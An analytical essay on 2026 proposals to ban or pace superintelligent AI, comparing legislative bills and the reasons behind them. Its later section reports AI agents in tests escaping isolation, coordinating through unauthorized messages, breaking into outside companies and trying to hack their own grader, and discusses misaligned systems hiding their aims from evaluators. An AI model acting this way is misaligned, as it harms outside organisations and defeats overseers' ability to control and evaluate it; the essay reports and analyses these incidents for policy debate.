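The British government declined to support Sobel's bill on the day he introduced it, though it was considering narrower measures against national security risks, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). Westminster Brief reported that ministers had already told the House of Lords that the definition of superintelligence and whether anyone could achieve it were debated. They preferred to rely on existing regulators and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government.

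Parliament set the second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, for 13 November 2026. Only a limited number of Fridays are set aside for private members' bills, which individual members introduce without the government's backing, and many are never debated. Even a bill that passes its second reading usually needs the government to find time for the later stages, so the refusal in September mattered more than the debate date.

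Sobel's case for the bill was more modest than the bill itself. In an article for PoliticsHome, he wrote that it would compel the government to reckon with the threat, and that Britain should put AI safety on the agenda when it chairs the G20 in 2027. He also cited a coalition of more than 125 parliamentarians who had called for binding regulation of the most powerful AI, which many people would support without wanting a ban.

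In the United States, Sanders introduced the Senate version (S. 5493) on 23 September and Casar the House version (H.R. 10538) the next day. Both went to committees and were still there in early November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the elections of 3 November gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Yassamin Ansari, one of the original sponsors in the House, has called for a pause and a ban on the first day of the new Congress. The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bills, because any bill that has not passed expires when a Congress ends in January.

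A bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority block a vote. Wiblin points out in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. If every Democrat voted for the ban, it would still need 4 Republican senators to pass, and 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans to override a veto. A veto is very likely, since Trump has said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and his administration has ruled out compulsory licensing of new models.

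It is also generous to assume that every Democrat would vote for the ban. By December, Democrats had produced milder alternatives, including Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could test advanced models and block dangerous ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists these three as the "serious" bills on frontier AI and leaves out the ban.

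Wiblin thinks 60 Senate votes for some AI bill are probably within reach, because several Republican senators have led efforts to regulate AI. He thinks overriding a veto might require weakening the bill until it was not especially useful. He expects the easiest agreements to be on protecting models from theft, controlling chip exports and perhaps requiring "kill switches". None of these measures requires a legal definition of superintelligence.

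## Reasons for a halt that need no sudden takeover

Six months before proposing a ban on superintelligence with Casar, Sanders introduced a bill to stop companies from building data centres, mainly because he feared for people's jobs. Other people want a halt because AI could slowly push humans out of running their own societies, because it already violates human rights, because terrorists or armies could use it, or because AI systems might suffer. Someone can hold any of these views and think a sudden takeover impossible. The views support different kinds of halt and lead to different opinions about when to lift one.

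### Gradual disempowerment

Institutions serve people partly because people control them openly, by voting or by choosing what to buy. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions also serve people because they need people in order to run. Companies need workers, and customers with wages to spend. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can strike, leave or refuse an order. If AI does the same work more cheaply, ordinary people lose this influence even if their legal rights stay the same.

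People could lose influence in the economy, culture and politics without anyone planning it. A company that replaces its staff with AI can cut its prices, and its competitors then have to do the same or close. As wages fall, the government collects more of its taxes from AI companies and less from workers, so it has more reason to please the companies. The companies can also spend more on lobbying and on AI-written media, which affect how people vote. Kulveit and colleagues think the losses in each area would reinforce one another until people could no longer reverse them. They compare the result to a rentier state, whose government lives on income such as oil revenue and so depends less on its citizens.

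Suppose, for example, that wages make up 60% of a country's income and profits the rest, and that the government taxes both at 30%. Workers then provide 60% of its revenue. If AI triples the country's income while wages fall to 5% of it, the government's revenue triples and workers provide only 5% of it. Their total pay falls to a quarter of what it was (3 × 5% = 15% of the original income, down from 60%). The government would then lose very little revenue in a general strike that would previously have bankrupted it.

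These figures are invented, and oil money doesn't always have this effect. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But Norway still needs people to staff its hospitals, schools and army, unlike a country where AI did all of that work.

Aligned AI would not remove the problem, because an aligned system does what its owner intends. A company's system would cut costs and a government's would watch protesters, as instructed. An owner who preferred to keep human staff would lose business to one who didn't. An optimist could reply that people's own aligned AI systems could warn them that they were losing influence and help them organise. This would work only if those systems could compete with those of companies and governments, which would have far more money to spend.

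Human values could start to lose influence over important work before AI replaces anyone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that workers will probably first have to compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If people in those teams let the assistant's values replace their own, and the teams win because they are more efficient, important work will increasingly reflect values that no human chose.

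The argument does not depend on a fast takeover, but it still depends on some form of permanent loss. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. This standard is hard to meet in a process that could last decades, because people would have to miss every chance to change course.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues' scenario and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms accumulate until society collapses. He objects that both include feedback that makes matters worse but none that makes them better, and that both describe societies sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička expects people to organise against AI, and others to organise against them. The campaigns for a halt are an example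 of the opposition he thinks the scenarios leave out. His argument is only partly reassuring, because he thinks the most serious disruptions may come from people's reactions to the expected arrival of advanced AI as well as from the AI itself.

#### What kind of halt it supports

The argument for a halt based on AI replacing people is more about deployment than training, because a model replaces people only when it is used. A compute cap like MIRI's would leave companies free to hand more and more work to existing models. Rules that reserved certain decisions for people, or limited how fast a government could automate its police or courts, would address the problem more directly. A training ban would still help if existing models are too weak to replace most workers, because it would keep stronger ones off the market.

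Kulveit and colleagues don't ask for a moratorium. They propose measuring human influence, limiting the influence of AI, strengthening people's control over institutions, and studying how to keep whole societies aligned with human interests. A halt based on their argument would end when people could show that they were able to keep their influence, or recover it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) lists the research this would take:

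- Researchers would have to distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence.
- They would have to find the tipping points beyond which human influence is badly compromised.
- They would have to measure which remedies work.

The paper warns that the decline could be too subtle for anyone to notice before people had given up their authority. This resembles the unknown-threshold premise and is a reason to slow deployment early. But a halt until researchers had finished all three tasks could last a very long time.

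### Jobs, wealth and the data centre bill

Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), S. 4214, in the U.S. Senate on 25 March. It would ban companies from starting, continuing or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passes laws to protect the public.

The first of the bill's two findings gives ten examples of what might go wrong, mostly from wealthy executives. Six concern AI or robots replacing workers. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, predicted that AI would eliminate half of American white-collar jobs within a decade, and Amazon reportedly plans to replace at least 600,000 warehouse workers with robots. Another example is a planned data centre in Louisiana that would use three times as much electricity as New Orleans. Only Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will "wipe us out" is explicitly about extinction. The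 predictions show that the executives expect to need fewer workers, but they are weak evidence of what will happen, since people who sell AI benefit when others think it can do almost any job.

The ban would apply to any site where a company develops or runs AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill doesn't define, and to sites above 20 megawatts with very dense racks or liquid cooling. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, so 20 megawatts is enough for roughly 14,000 of them. MIRI's agreement would require owners to register any cluster of more than 16 H100s.

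The moratorium would last until new laws ensured several things:

- The federal government would approve AI products before release, after checking that they did not threaten working families, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
- Workers would share the gains from AI, and policies would be in place to prevent AI from displacing them.
- New data centres would not raise electricity bills or worsen climate change, and would create union jobs without government subsidies.
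- Affected communities could approve or reject a data centre.

One of the laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium, so a president who wanted to keep it could veto that law, even if Congress thought it had met every condition.

The bill restricts construction, so companies could go on training and selling models in their existing data centres. The ban would still slow the spread of AI, since running a model for millions of customers takes a lot of computing power. For someone worried about jobs, that makes it more useful than a cap on training. But it wouldn't bring back jobs that existing models had already replaced, and taxes on AI profits or payments to displaced workers might help those workers more. A halt would add bargaining power, because companies that wanted to build again would have a reason to support laws that shared the gains from AI.

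This argument depends only on the weaker claim that AI can replace many workers and that its owners would otherwise keep most of the profits, not on any of the six premises.

### Human rights, the environment and consent

On 29 September 2026, more than 60 civil society organisations and experts called for an immediate global moratorium on frontier AI (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*). They work on subjects such as digital rights, labour, racial justice and the environment. The Nigerian press-freedom group Media Rights Agenda reprinted the statement in *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026).

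They define frontier AI as advanced or autonomous models that could cause people "severe or widespread harm". They want governments to ban its development, financing and sale and to start negotiating a binding agreement. They also ask companies to stop deploying such models and investors to stop funding them. Read literally, the demand on companies would take existing frontier models off the market, which MIRI's agreement would not do.

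The statement doesn't mention a takeover, sudden or otherwise. One sentence says that experts warn of an existential threat, and the next turns to harms that AI is "already" causing, including mass fraud, surveillance, weapons, misinformation, the loss of entry-level jobs, and concentrated power and wealth. The signatories come closest to the takeover argument in one of their five conditions for lifting the moratorium:

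1. Independent assessors must certify advanced models before release, and each model must have effective means of containment and shutdown.
2. Companies must disclose what they spend on safety, along with serious incidents and failed tests.
3. Companies must identify and prevent harm to human rights and the environment, and their executives must be liable under civil and criminal law.
4. Governments must ban capabilities that nobody can reliably control, including "recursive self-improvement that could outrun our ability to contain it".
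5. Governments must strictly control the use of AI in critical sectors such as health and finance.

The fourth condition would require governments to keep its ban in force after the moratorium ended and other frontier work resumed. That condition includes a form of the speed premise, but the other four would make sense even if AI could never overpower anyone.

Groups like these used to be wary of arguments about extinction. At the time of the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, the AI Now Institute's *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation* urged governments to put well-established harms first. In February 2025, Amnesty International, the French human rights league LDH and others called possible future existential risks "a distraction", according to a copy of Le Monde's *AI as it is being developed is fuelling a global system* (2025). By September 2026, a similar group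 of organisations was using the existential warning to support its own demands. One reason the signatories give for the change is that AI developers themselves now accept the need to slow down. A day after their statement, the Business and Human Rights Centre published an opinion piece titled *A global moratorium is the only path to avoid AI apocalypse*, so takeover-like fears do exist within this movement.

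#### The consent argument

The signatories also object that a "handful of private companies" decides how much danger the public must accept. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, made the same complaint that month, saying that the world relies on a few powerful companies to make the right choices "for all of humanity" (The Straits Times, *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI*).

The argument from consent, like the public buy-in condition in the 2025 statement, doesn't depend on how dangerous AI is. People may reasonably refuse to let strangers take even a small risk with their lives. The halt would end when the public agreed, through some fair procedure, to go ahead. If voters approved a dangerous project, someone who cared only about consent would have to accept it, but someone who feared a takeover could still object.

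People concerned about rights and consent don't always call for a halt. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Türk asked for agreed international limits on AI. The Tribune's *At a watershed moment for AI* reports that, in a letter a week later, he asked companies for stronger monitoring, shared information about incidents and human rights checks. The civil society groups reject voluntary measures because, they argue, companies return to rapid development after every warning. Their case for a moratorium therefore depends on the judgment that regulators can't impose safeguards while development continues.

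### Misuse and war

Misuse requires a person who intends harm, so a regulator can try to keep AI away from dangerous people without stopping anyone from building it.

Suppose that ten million people use an AI model and that one in a million of them, or ten people, wants to release a deadly virus. Suppose also that the model raises each one's yearly chance of success from 0.1% to 1%. With open access, the average number of attacks is

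10 × 1% = 0.1 a year,

against 0.01 without the model. Now suppose that a licence allows only 10,000 biologists to use the dangerous functions. Even if the vetting were useless and biologists were no better behaved than anyone else, the average would be about 0.0101 a year. The licence would prevent almost as many attacks as a halt, and everyone could still use the model for other purposes.

The licence works only if nobody steals or publishes the model. With a 10% chance of theft or publication, the average would rise to about 0.019 a year, nearly twice the figure under a halt, and nobody could take the published copies back. RAND's finding that companies can't yet protect their models from the best state hackers is therefore one of the better reasons to prefer a halt. It supports a halt to training models with those particular abilities until developers can secure them, but gives little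 reason to stop a model that lacks them.

Many people who worry about misuse ask for bans on particular uses. CIVICUS Lens' *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation* describes a proposed treaty with a list of prohibited uses and behaviours, ways to verify that countries comply, and an independent body to enforce the rules. The journalist Maria Ressa announced a similar appeal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, at the United Nations in September 2025, according to CeSIA (2025), a French AI safety nonprofit. Cyberattacks are harder to regulate with a list, because defenders need the same skills as attackers. A regulator would have to judge the user's purpose, so access limits would probably do more than a ban on the ability.

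Military use is different because the state is both the user and the regulator. Some critics object to uses that already exist. Giulio Coppi, a humanitarian officer at the digital rights group Access Now, argued in its *AI Action Summit* that military AI should protect civilians or "not be developed at all". His argument would support a ban, possibly permanent, on certain weapons.

Fear of an arms race is another reason for a halt. A government might attack a rival that it expects to gain a decisive lead in AI. If it thought defeat would be twice as bad as a war now, it would be tempted to attack once it put the chance of defeat above one half. A licence issued by the rival's own government would hardly reassure it, but inspections and equal limits like those in MIRI's agreement might. A complete halt is necessary only if inspectors would find that one side was about to win, or if neither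 side could verify a limit. The halt would need to cover the rivals and could end when they trusted each other's reports.

### Possible suffering of AI systems

In 2021, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed a worldwide moratorium to protect the machines themselves. Until 2050, it would ban research that directly aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He called such consciousness *synthetic phenomenology*.

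Metzinger's main worry was that a conscious machine might suffer, and that people could copy it very easily. If a system had a 1% chance of being able to suffer, and companies ran 100 million copies, the expected number of suffering machines would be one million. He suggested that a machine could suffer only if it met several conditions, including being conscious, having a conscious model of itself and having states that it experiences as bad. Researchers would refine these conditions over time, and governments could then lift the ban before 2050, narrow it to certain kinds of system or extend it.

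One objection is that nobody could apply the rule, because scientists have no agreed theory of consciousness. A developer could honestly say that it did not "knowingly" risk creating consciousness. A strict regulator could reach the opposite conclusion and stop most work on advanced AI. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues compared existing systems with the main scientific theories of consciousness. They found no strong candidate for consciousness, but no obvious technical barrier to building one.

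Another objection is that the ban could prevent the research needed to end it. Butlin and Theodoros Lappas later proposed a milder policy, under which researchers could try to build conscious systems if the work would greatly improve understanding of consciousness and they took effective steps to limit suffering. They also recommended proceeding in stages. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that developers should avoid doubtful cases and build only systems that clearly have moral claims or clearly lack them. Following his rule would also require some theory of which systems fall into each group.

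The argument that AI systems might suffer depends on none of the six premises. A perfectly aligned system could still suffer, and so could a weak one. If existing models might suffer, that is also a reason to stop running them, which hardly anyone who fears a takeover asks for. Some alignment methods might themselves count as harm, since researchers train systems on their failures, deceive them in tests and shut them down.

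### Where the arguments support the same rule

Many of these people could support the same legal provision. S. 4214 would require the United States to stop exporting AI hardware for data centres, or for large-scale training and deployment, to countries without comparable laws. Someone worried about jobs would want this rule because companies could otherwise build abroad and keep the profits. Yudkowsky's reason was that a superintelligence could kill Americans from anywhere.

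A ban on recursive self-improvement could attract an even broader group. People who fear a takeover see it as a way to prevent an intelligence explosion. The civil society groups want it because they doubt that anyone could contain the result. Someone concerned about gradual disempowerment could support it to keep people deciding what kind of AI to build, and a union might support it to protect research jobs.

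The supporters would disagree about how long the rule should last and how far governments should go to enforce it.

| Reason for a halt | What would end it | Does it have to be worldwide? | Force against outsiders | Existing systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover | Developers know how to align or control a superintelligence | Yes | Some advocates accept it as a last resort | Usually stay in use |
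| Gradual disempowerment | People can keep or recover their influence | Preferably, because competition drives the process | Hard to justify, since a country mostly harms its own people first | Covered |
| Jobs and wealth | Laws share the gains and protect workers | No, though trade rules would help | None | Stay in use under S. 4214 |
| Rights and consent | Safeguards are in force, or the public agrees | Each country can protect its own people, though the 2026 call is global | None | Off the market under the 2026 call |
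| Misuse | Developers can control access and prevent theft | As far as stolen models can spread | Perhaps, against a state that arms terrorists | Dangerous ones covered |
| War | Rivals trust verified limits | Only the rivals | Defeats the purpose | Mainly military ones |
| AI suffering | Researchers know which systems can suffer, or 2050 arrives | Yes, since suffering matters anywhere | Hard to justify on so uncertain a danger | Covered if they might suffer |

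Supporters of a halt disagree most sharply about the use of force. Bombing a foreign data centre could make sense to someone who thought the AI being developed there might kill everyone on Earth. It would make no sense as a way to protect American jobs, and someone who wanted a halt to prevent war would oppose it. An alliance for a treaty like MIRI's could therefore break up over Article XII, its provision on force, even if every member supported the training limits.

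Supporters of a halt also disagree about existing systems. A government that adopted MIRI's training cap could satisfy people who fear a takeover while companies went on replacing workers with the models they already had. Removing those models from the market but allowing research to continue in secure laboratories would help the workers but do very little about a system that escaped during training.

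### The objection about when to lift a ban

Critics say, with some justification, that such broad alliances hide disagreement about when a ban should end. Supporters of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the technology institute of the AFL-CIO (the largest American union federation), the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, PauseAI and ControlAI. These groups all want people to stay in charge of AI, but a labour contract that satisfied the actors would not meet PauseAI's demand for guaranteed safety. The early signatories of the 2023 pause letter were similarly divided, since most who answered the student survey didn't expect an apocalypse.

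Supporters of broad statements answer that people can agree to stop before they agree on when to start again. Scott Alexander and Tegmark defended the 2025 statement in roughly this way. Team Human's *#TeamHuman* pledge, which popular video creators promote, also leaves the terms to later negotiation. Its supporters ask for "a global slowdown through international agreements", and its website lists scams, deepfakes and competition for artists alongside the danger of losing control. This answer is reasonable for a petition but less satisfactory for a law, because a court or regulator has to know whether the ban still applies.

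The civil society groups gave a more definite answer when they listed five conditions and required all of them. Each group can then see that its own concern has to be met before the moratorium ends. The drawback is that a ban with many conditions may last longer than any one member wants. If each of the five had a 70% chance of being met within ten years, independently of the others, the chance that all five would be met is

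0.7^5 ≈ 0.17,

or about 17%. The true chance would probably be higher, because a government that was willing to meet one condition would be more likely to meet the rest. But a member who cared only about worker protections might see them enacted in the second year and have no further reason to support a ban that was costing jobs in construction.

A government that wanted to end the moratorium could first offer the unions a generous settlement. People who feared a takeover would then have fewer allies in defending the ban, and their condition for lifting it is likely to take the longest to meet.

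## Pacing or prohibition after the agent incidents of 2026

In 2026 some of the pressure to slow AI development came from the companies building the most advanced systems. Over the summer, the public learned that AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside organisations. In September the chief executives of both companies said the industry should slow down, but they did not ask for a halt. Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence thought the same incidents showed that slowing down would not be enough.

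### What the agents did

An agent is an AI system that works through a long task by itself. In July OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when a large group of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

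In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that the agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". They attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack the system that graded them. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

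Amodei added that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. The public record is still incomplete. Wiblin wants Congress to make OpenAI's staff testify under oath about a hack in which a swarm of agents took over one of the company's research clusters.

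### What the incidents show about each premise

The incidents support the misalignment premise the most. Most earlier evidence came from artificial experiments, but these agents attacked real companies against their developers' wishes. As MIRI's argument about resources would predict, agents broke into other people's computers in pursuit of a test score. On the other hand, OpenAI had asked its agents to hack something, and Anthropic's tests were badly set up. Better isolation, which is ordinary engineering, might have prevented much of this. Wiblin also lists long-term power seeking among the things a worse incident might reveal, which suggests that he did not see it in July.

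The incidents are weaker evidence for reach, because breaking into one company is far from overpowering a state. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is a forecast, and even that damage would fall well short of a takeover.

Both sides of the debate cite the fact that people found and stopped the agents. Critics of the no-recovery premise see July as the kind of survivable warning that Christiano and Kraus expected. Amodei concludes instead that a swarm with the same misalignment and greater abilities could have been catastrophic. The dates give his worry some support. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents only on the 20th. That nine-day span is tolerable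 when the attackers can't keep what they take, but a botnet that doubled in size every day would grow 512-fold (2^9) in the same time.

The incidents modestly support the unknown-threshold premise, because the harm came from the test that was supposed to measure the danger. They happened at two of the most advanced companies, one of which has campaigned for caution. For the any-developer premise, this suggests that good intentions don't prevent such failures, but it is no evidence about what a small developer could do.

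### How much AI is speeding up AI research

The incidents provide almost no evidence about the speed premise. The best evidence comes from measurements of AI research itself, though the early evidence was easy to dismiss. When Anthropic pointed to how much of its code AI was writing, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa granted that the technology was helpful but saw no cause for concern, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, said the big companies were jumping on a "hype train".

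In September Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research and development that its Claude models "lead". That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervised the work.

A more useful question is whether progress has sped up. Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). In its public risk report that August, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up progress considerably but less than doubled its pace. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a private version of the report gave a less certain estimate, centered just below a doubling. Anthropic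 thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded a doubling.

METR staff then spent 11 weeks at the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was published on 5 November. Its main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds staff members' estimates of their own productivity.

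| Measure | Speed-up | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR | Depends on evidence that the public can't see |
| Anthropic's benchmark scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Between 1.1 and 2.9 under other analysis choices |
| The same analysis with every developer's models included | 1.4 times | Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, or its models less tuned to benchmarks |
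| Staff productivity, as reported by users of the best internal model | About 12 times | Informal polls and interviews |

METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the current speed-up was due to AI. Combining this with a total of two gives

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74,

so AI alone would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast, slightly short of a doubling. With METR's low and high figures, 1.3 and 3, the same calculation gives 1.2 and 2.4. The evidence is therefore consistent with Anthropic's claim that AI had not doubled its progress, and also with the opposite.

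Outsiders cannot properly check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. This argument is reasonable, though McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets.

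#### Why 12 times the productivity might only double progress

The gap between 12 and 2 matters for the theory of an intelligence explosion. The staff may simply have exaggerated. But researchers also have to wait for experiments to run on a limited number of chips, and AI that writes code faster doesn't shorten the wait. Let *w* be the share of research time that AI makes 12 times as fast. Progress doubles when

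w / 12 + (1 − w) = 1/2,

which gives *w* ≈ 0.55. The remaining 45% sets a ceiling, since even infinitely fast researchers could then speed progress up only 1 / 0.45 ≈ 2.2 times. If the true gain in productivity was threefold, *w* would be 0.75 and the ceiling fourfold. This is a crude model, and the ceiling would rise if AI also learned to get more out of each experiment. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress.

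Tom Davidson, whose takeoff model Scott Alexander described in 2023, makes a related distinction in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026) between how soon AI will automate AI research and whether automated research would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence. METR's findings led him to expect automated AI research much sooner. They raised his estimate of the chance of sustained acceleration only moderately, because a shortage of computing power might still slow progress later. He called an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

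Other forecasters shifted their estimates further. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, had given a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would exist before 2029. After METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected one in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development substantially. They consider AI researchers superhuman at roughly the point when a company would rather keep them than the best human ones. Their forecast is subject to all the uncertainty in METR's estimate.

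### The proposals to slow down together

In July more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*). The request was cautious, since a government could build such tools without ever using them. The AI Futures Project takes pacing to mean controlling when developers may build AI above a specified level of ability.

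In his essay of 12 September, Amodei argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them would have taught researchers little about alignment. Belrose had made a similar objection to the 2023 letter. By 2026 Amodei considered the models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He now believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well.

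His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
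3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The 2023 letter failed because no organisation could have verified a pause, and the first step is a response to that problem. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. In his proposal, they would check and report but could not stop a training run.

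OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with Amodei and also promised to admit evaluators. Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI supported the call too, according to The Indian Express, while Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia opposed it. Musk's support was limited. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports his view that research itself was unlikely to slow, but that companies could hold new abilities back from public release. That would help against misuse but do little about a system that escaped from its developer, and the Hugging Face attack happened during an internal test.

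In November, Amodei (2026) turned the idea into principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which calls for risk assessments, independent testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent *full* recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier. If "full" means that people have left the research process, the speed limits would permit the acceleration that worries Amodei now, because METR found that AI accounted for most of the speed-up in Anthropic's research while people still controlled it.

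Critics doubted that the industry should design its own restraints. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The access promised to evaluators may also be shrinking. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praised the commitment to evaluators but thought the companies were not giving them the same access as employees, partly to hide intellectual property.

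### Pacing needs a danger that people can see coming

A slower pace helps only if people learn something in the extra time. Suppose that a system capable of takeover is *T* years away at the present pace, that pacing adds *D* years, and that researchers need *Y* years to learn how to align such a system. Pacing is enough when

T + D ≥ Y.

If *T* is one year and pacing adds two, that is enough for a problem that can be solved within three years. If the problem takes 30, as Yudkowsky guessed in 2023, pacing would have to add 29, which amounts to a prohibition. Amodei and his critics therefore disagree mostly about *Y*, the time needed to solve the problem. The size of the slowdown matters too. Halving Anthropic's present pace would only return it to its speed of 2024 and 2025, which was fast enough to alarm the signers of the 2025 statement.

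The plan also requires someone to notice when time has run out. Like the conditional pause that Hubinger defended in 2023, it assumes that danger grows in steps and that each step leaves signs evaluators can recognize before the next one. If a misaligned system can hide its aims until it is strong enough to take over, evaluators may approve every step up to the last.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had by 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had unusually good access for an outside evaluator, yet it published this doubt almost four months after that date. At twice the old pace, four months bring as much progress as eight months used to. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty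 and colleagues also warned, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

Pacing would still help if evaluators caught only some of the dangers. Embedded staff might well have noticed 1,200 agents exchanging unauthorized messages. Wiblin, who thinks misaligned superintelligence is more likely than not without a slowdown, wants at least a slower race while models are around the human level. Companies could then test their models' character and check the work the models do for them.

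### The reply from supporters of a ban

Andrea Miotti of ControlAI rejected the companies' proposal within days, arguing in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing the path to superintelligence "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". He described superintelligence as swarms of fully autonomous systems that no human can control. He also cited Jacob Coxon, an engineer who had just left Anthropic, who said that the people building superintelligence believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

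"Nothing" is too strong. If *Y* is finite and researchers use the delay, they will be closer to a solution when the critical system arrives. Miotti is right if nobody can solve alignment within any delay the companies would accept, or if nobody could tell that they had solved it. He sees no technical solution in sight. On that view, pacing only delays the disaster by a year or two, and it might also lead governments to think they had dealt with the problem.

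His colleague Amadori had made a related complaint in June about an earlier policy essay by Amodei, writing that governments have to restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide because restrictions on deployment come too late. The escape from an OpenAI test a few weeks later fits Amadori's argument.

Amodei argues that stopping is "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz pointed out that the first reason counts only against a pause that China does not join, and asked whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. The question usefully separates Amodei's claim that a pause is infeasible from his claim that it is undesirable. If he would still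 say no, his case rests on AI's benefits and on the claim that developers can build it safely. Mowshowitz found no explanation of why Amodei believes they can.

#### Could anyone agree on a ban and enforce it?

Miotti wants the United States and its allies to ban superintelligence at home, sign bilateral agreements with other countries, and deter everyone else. He does not propose a global regulator. Like PauseAI, he would use control of the chip supply as leverage over outsiders. In his June essay for Persuasion, he noted that the Federation of American Scientists had used freely available satellite images to follow the construction of a large data centre in the United Arab Emirates. He warned that better chips and methods could make such monitoring impossible within a few years.

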